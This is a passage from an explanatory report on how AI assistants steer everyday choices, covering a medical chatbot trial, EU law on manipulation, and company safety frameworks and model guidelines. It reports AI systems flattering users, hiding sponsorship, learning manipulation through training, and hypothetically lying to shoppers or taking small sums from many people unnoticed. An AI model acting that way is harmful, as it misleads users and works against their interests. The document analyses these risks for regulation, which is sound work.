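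The chatbot was consistently more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests, although nobody had set it up to sell anything. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to AI companies' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to face a claim over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test.

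Medical decisions moved in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, prescriptions among users fell by 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. That is close to the 29-point effect in the index-fund experiment, but this study involved real patients and doctors.

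This is the strongest evidence that a lean in everyday AI advice changes decisions that matter, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients were probably better off without them, while others may have missed a drug they needed or paid for an unnecessary test. Total spending did not change, and patients were, if anything, slightly less likely to return within two weeks. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the overall effect was good or bad.

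The trial also provides early evidence, which the researchers call suggestive, on whether the effects of everyday advice last. In the following months, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, about 60% of the original effect, while the effect on prescriptions faded.

The same method would work for shopping. A company could randomly vary which product its assistant names first and link the conversations to purchases, returns and later complaints. Retailers and AI companies hold most of the necessary data, and a purchasing agent would record both the advice and the order. The outcomes of relationship advice aren't recorded this way, so researchers would have to follow up with people weeks or months later, as Anthropic proposes to do through interviews.

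Studies of political persuasion face a different obstacle, the secret ballot. Researchers can match users to public records of who voted, as the Facebook turnout trial did, or to donations and petition signatures, but not to the candidate they chose. Even with full access to an assistant's logs, they would have to rely on what voters say they did, or randomly vary the assistant's answers between districts and compare the election results.

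## What laws and company safety policies count as harmful influence

If everyday steering gets less scrutiny than political persuasion, the difference should be visible in the rules. The European Union is a good place to check because it has laws on manipulative AI, political advertising and unfair selling.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited some uses of AI, including certain kinds of manipulation. Companies that violate Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

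The ban on manipulation applies when three things are true of an AI system:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

None of these conditions mentions a topic, so the ban could apply to advice about buying a kettle as well as advice about a ballot measure. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

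The Commission reads the first condition broadly. It covers manipulation that nobody intended, because a system can learn to manipulate from training on human feedback, which is probably also how models learn to flatter. A provider can escape the ban if the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken reasonable precautions. Influence that people notice can still be illegal if they can't resist it. This rule is sensible, since sponsorship labels did little to weaken the sales pitch in the e-book experiment.

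The second condition requires a substantial effect on behaviour, which authorities would normally judge by the effect on an average member of the affected group. If steering changes two choices in a hundred, the average user chooses the same product as before. A company could therefore argue that it has not materially distorted behaviour, even if it has redirected millions of purchases.

### A one-euro loss, ten million times

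Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells people that a cheap kettle is out of stock, and 10 million of them each pay €1 more for another. The loss per person is about the same as the extra spending caused by Zac and Gal's steering chatbot, and the total loss is €10 million. The lie is deceptive and changes what people buy, so it probably meets the first two conditions.

The guidelines are ambiguous on the third, whether the harm is significant. The number of people affected and cumulative effects are both relevant, but the European Commission also writes that individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case", and a loss of €1 is neither. The most natural reading is that a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse but can't make a trivial one significant, so the kettle lie would probably escape the ban.

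Small harms are much more likely to count when they build up for one person than when they are spread across many people, because the guidelines give less weight to short-lived, reversible effects unless they are frequent. The guidelines also recognise that psychological harm can build up unnoticed. For a financial example, an assistant that overcharged someone by €1 a day would cost them €365 a year, which could be significant for a person on a low income.

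A court could take a broader view. To define significant harm, the guidelines draw on two nature conservation judgments, one about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other about a road near Galway. EU conservation law requires authorities to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects, because many small intrusions can ruin a habitat. The comparison is imperfect because all the damage to a habitat falls on the same place, while the kettle buyers lose only €1 each.

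Article 5 does cover grave harm from everyday advice. One example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. Others involve fraudulent products and unnecessary insurance sold to older people.

Political influence fits the ban less well. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mentions wider harm to society mostly as something that can make these worse. If a chatbot persuades someone to vote for a different candidate, that person has suffered none of the main types. A chatbot that argues openly and accurately for a candidate is persuading people lawfully, however many it convinces.

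### Rules written for politics

Other EU rules do single out politics. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The high-risk list also includes credit scoring, but not ordinary shopping or relationship advice.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, advertisers must disclose that an advertisement is political and explain how they targeted it, including any use of AI. They may target people online only with data those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. They may not target anyone more than a year below voting age or use profiles based on sensitive data, such as religion or health.

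These duties apply regardless of harm. A political advertisement needs a label even if it persuades nobody, whereas the AI Act requires proof that manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. In this respect, the law does scrutinize politics more closely.

But these rules concern political advertisements and how advertisers target them. If someone asks an assistant about rent control and the answer has a slant from training, there is no advertiser to make a disclosure. The rules therefore offer little protection against a hidden slant in a widely used assistant.

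The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing influence on a whole population. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, including effects on elections and consumer protection. These duties apply only to services that the Commission has formally designated as very large, so chatbots without that designation are not covered.

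### Consumer law and the missing threshold

The lie about the kettle would almost certainly break EU consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force since 2005, bans misleading and aggressive selling. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law, unlike the AI Act, does not require significant harm, so a loss of €1 is enough.

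This law therefore protects shoppers but not voters. A seller who invents a fact about a kettle breaks it, but a campaign that invents a statistic about immigration does not, because the campaign isn't selling anything. The claim that everyday steering gets less scrutiny is wrong in cases like this.

Subtle steering is harder to prosecute than a lie. Zac and Gal note that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertisements, while a chatbot can influence people through which products it mentions and how warmly it describes them. Under EU law, accurate information can still be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. But an authority would have to show that a sentence about a T-shirt lasting longer misled the average shopper, which is much harder than showing that a cheap kettle was in stock when the chatbot said it wasn't.

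Zac and Gal suggest going further and giving AI companies a duty to act in users' interests, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. That duty would cover a chatbot that steers users towards expensive brands, even if no one proved deception. They also found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in their chatbots' conversations with moderate accuracy. Authorities could use such a model to choose which conversations to inspect more closely, but not to decide cases.

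Enforcement is weak even where the law is clear. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive website designs, but that these have spread anyway because regulators must carry out complex assessments to establish that a design is unfair. The author advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

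### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

For AI assistants, the Digital Fairness Act's main addition would be a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would cover every business with an online interface. The Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements across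 much of the EU.

The proposal also blacklists ten manipulative designs, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Authorities would not have to prove that each use of these designs is unfair, and the Commission could add designs to the list without a new law. If evidence showed that a particular chatbot tactic was harmful, the Commission could ban it quickly by adding it to the list.

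The Commission justifies the law by adding up losses across consumers, the kind of total that Article 5 seems to disregard. It estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each of the EU's about 450 million residents, so the prevention paradox applies here too. The €13.7 billion is a forecast for the whole package, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

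The table compares how these laws would treat the kettle lie.

| Law | Harm an authority must show | €1 lost by each of 10 million buyers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Probably allowed |
| Political advertising regulation | None | Not covered |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None, if the practice is likely to change a commercial decision | Banned |
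| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | None, on the same basis | Would remain banned |

Consumer law may cover some flattery. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which confirms how authorities already interpret the directive. A company whose assistant flatters people to keep them talking could therefore be influencing such a decision. Even then, the law would not address the main harm in the quarrel example, which is that the user never apologises to his brother.

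The proposal deals separately with addictive features, which include certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that companies would mostly just have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience. Research on nudges suggests that the default matters more than the option to change it, because many people never do. People who enjoy being told they were right have particularly little reason to look for a way to turn off an AI's flattery.

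Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already covers these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* concedes that some of the aims overlap with current rules. The companies are right that existing law covers the kettle lie. The new law would add most where current rules are general and cases take years. It also includes rules on AI agents that act for consumers, though Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these would protect consumers well.

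### What AI companies test for

Companies have their own rules, which apply worldwide. A *frontier safety framework* lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for in its most powerful models and the precautions it will take if it finds them.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the danger level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues build on tests that Google reported under this framework. Two of their three topics, finance and health, are everyday topics.

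Akbulut and colleagues measured effects too small to count as significant harm under the AI Act, partly because it would be unethical to seriously harm participants. They also counted attempts at manipulation, successful or not, because a developer can observe attempts before releasing a model but can see harm to the public only after release. This approach can detect diffuse steering, but the framework's danger level still refers to severe harm.

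OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a risk, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its behaviour guidelines, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The restrictions and investigations are mainly about politics. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include.

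OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess their most powerful models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, even if their own safety frameworks leave persuasion out. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes influence on large populations, but it emphasises strategic distortion of beliefs and behaviour and mentions damage to democratic processes. A slight preference for famous kettle brands in AI shopping advice fits this description poorly.

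### What companies tell their models to do

Behaviour guidelines, which describe how a model should treat users, come much closer to covering everyday steering. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibits its assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as ways of steering, so a model could break the rule without making a false statement.

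Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. It says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. It also says that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A threshold of harm per person does not account for this scale.

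Both sets of guidelines apply to advice about buying a kettle or handling a quarrel as much as to advice about elections. But they are aims for training, and outsiders can't fine a company for missing them. Models do not always meet them either. GPT-5.1 usually failed to disclose the sponsorship in the flight experiment, and Claude flattered users in a quarter of conversations about relationships.

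OpenAI makes a more specific promise, that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers. When it began testing advertisements in February 2026, it also said that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Only adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier see advertisements. BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails* reports that OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to advertisements. People on the free tier can opt out, but they then get fewer daily messages.

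If OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, ChatGPT will not make sponsored recommendations. But the promise does not cover other businesses that build assistants on OpenAI's models and write their own instructions, as the researchers did in the flight experiment. A false public promise about how a product works could be a misleading practice under consumer law, so the promise has more legal force than a line in a behaviour guideline.

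### Which harms should have priority

There is a good case for concentrating on grave political harms. Consumer authorities can order refunds for overcharged shoppers, but voters have no equivalent of consumer law, and no refund can make up for a stolen election. Regulators also have limited staff, and stopping one rigged assistant before a vote may do more good than pursuing a thousand slanted product lists. Severe penalties need a high threshold for harm, because without one the AI Act's ban could extend to ordinary advertising, which the Act explicitly does not treat as manipulative in itself.

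The most serious political harms are often hard to identify. A shopper can see an extra euro on a receipt, but the secret ballot hides which votes an assistant changed. A regulator that waited for proof of harm to an election would usually act too late, which is a reason for political rules to require disclosure rather than depend on such proof.

The case against per-person thresholds is that they reward companies for taking a little from many people instead of a lot from a few. An assistant that cheats 1,000 customers out of €10,000 each will attract complaints, lawsuits and probably a penalty under Article 5. An assistant that takes €1 from each of 10 million customers makes the same €10 million, but hardly anyone has a reason to complain. A system that learns to raise revenue while avoiding complaints would tend towards the second strategy without anyone choosing it.

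Regulators could address this by considering a company's total gain from steering as well as the worst loss to any one person. They would need evidence of an actual loss, because steering can affect millions of people without costing them anything, as Amazon's preference for its own brands apparently did. Consumer law already lets authorities act on small losses from purchases, so better access to company records would probably help more than a new ban.

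People have much weaker protection when the advice involves no purchase. When an assistant tells a man that his brother owes him an apology, there is usually no seller, no political message and no harm serious enough for Article 5. Unless a regulator can show that this flattery was meant to keep him using the service, only the company's own rules clearly apply.
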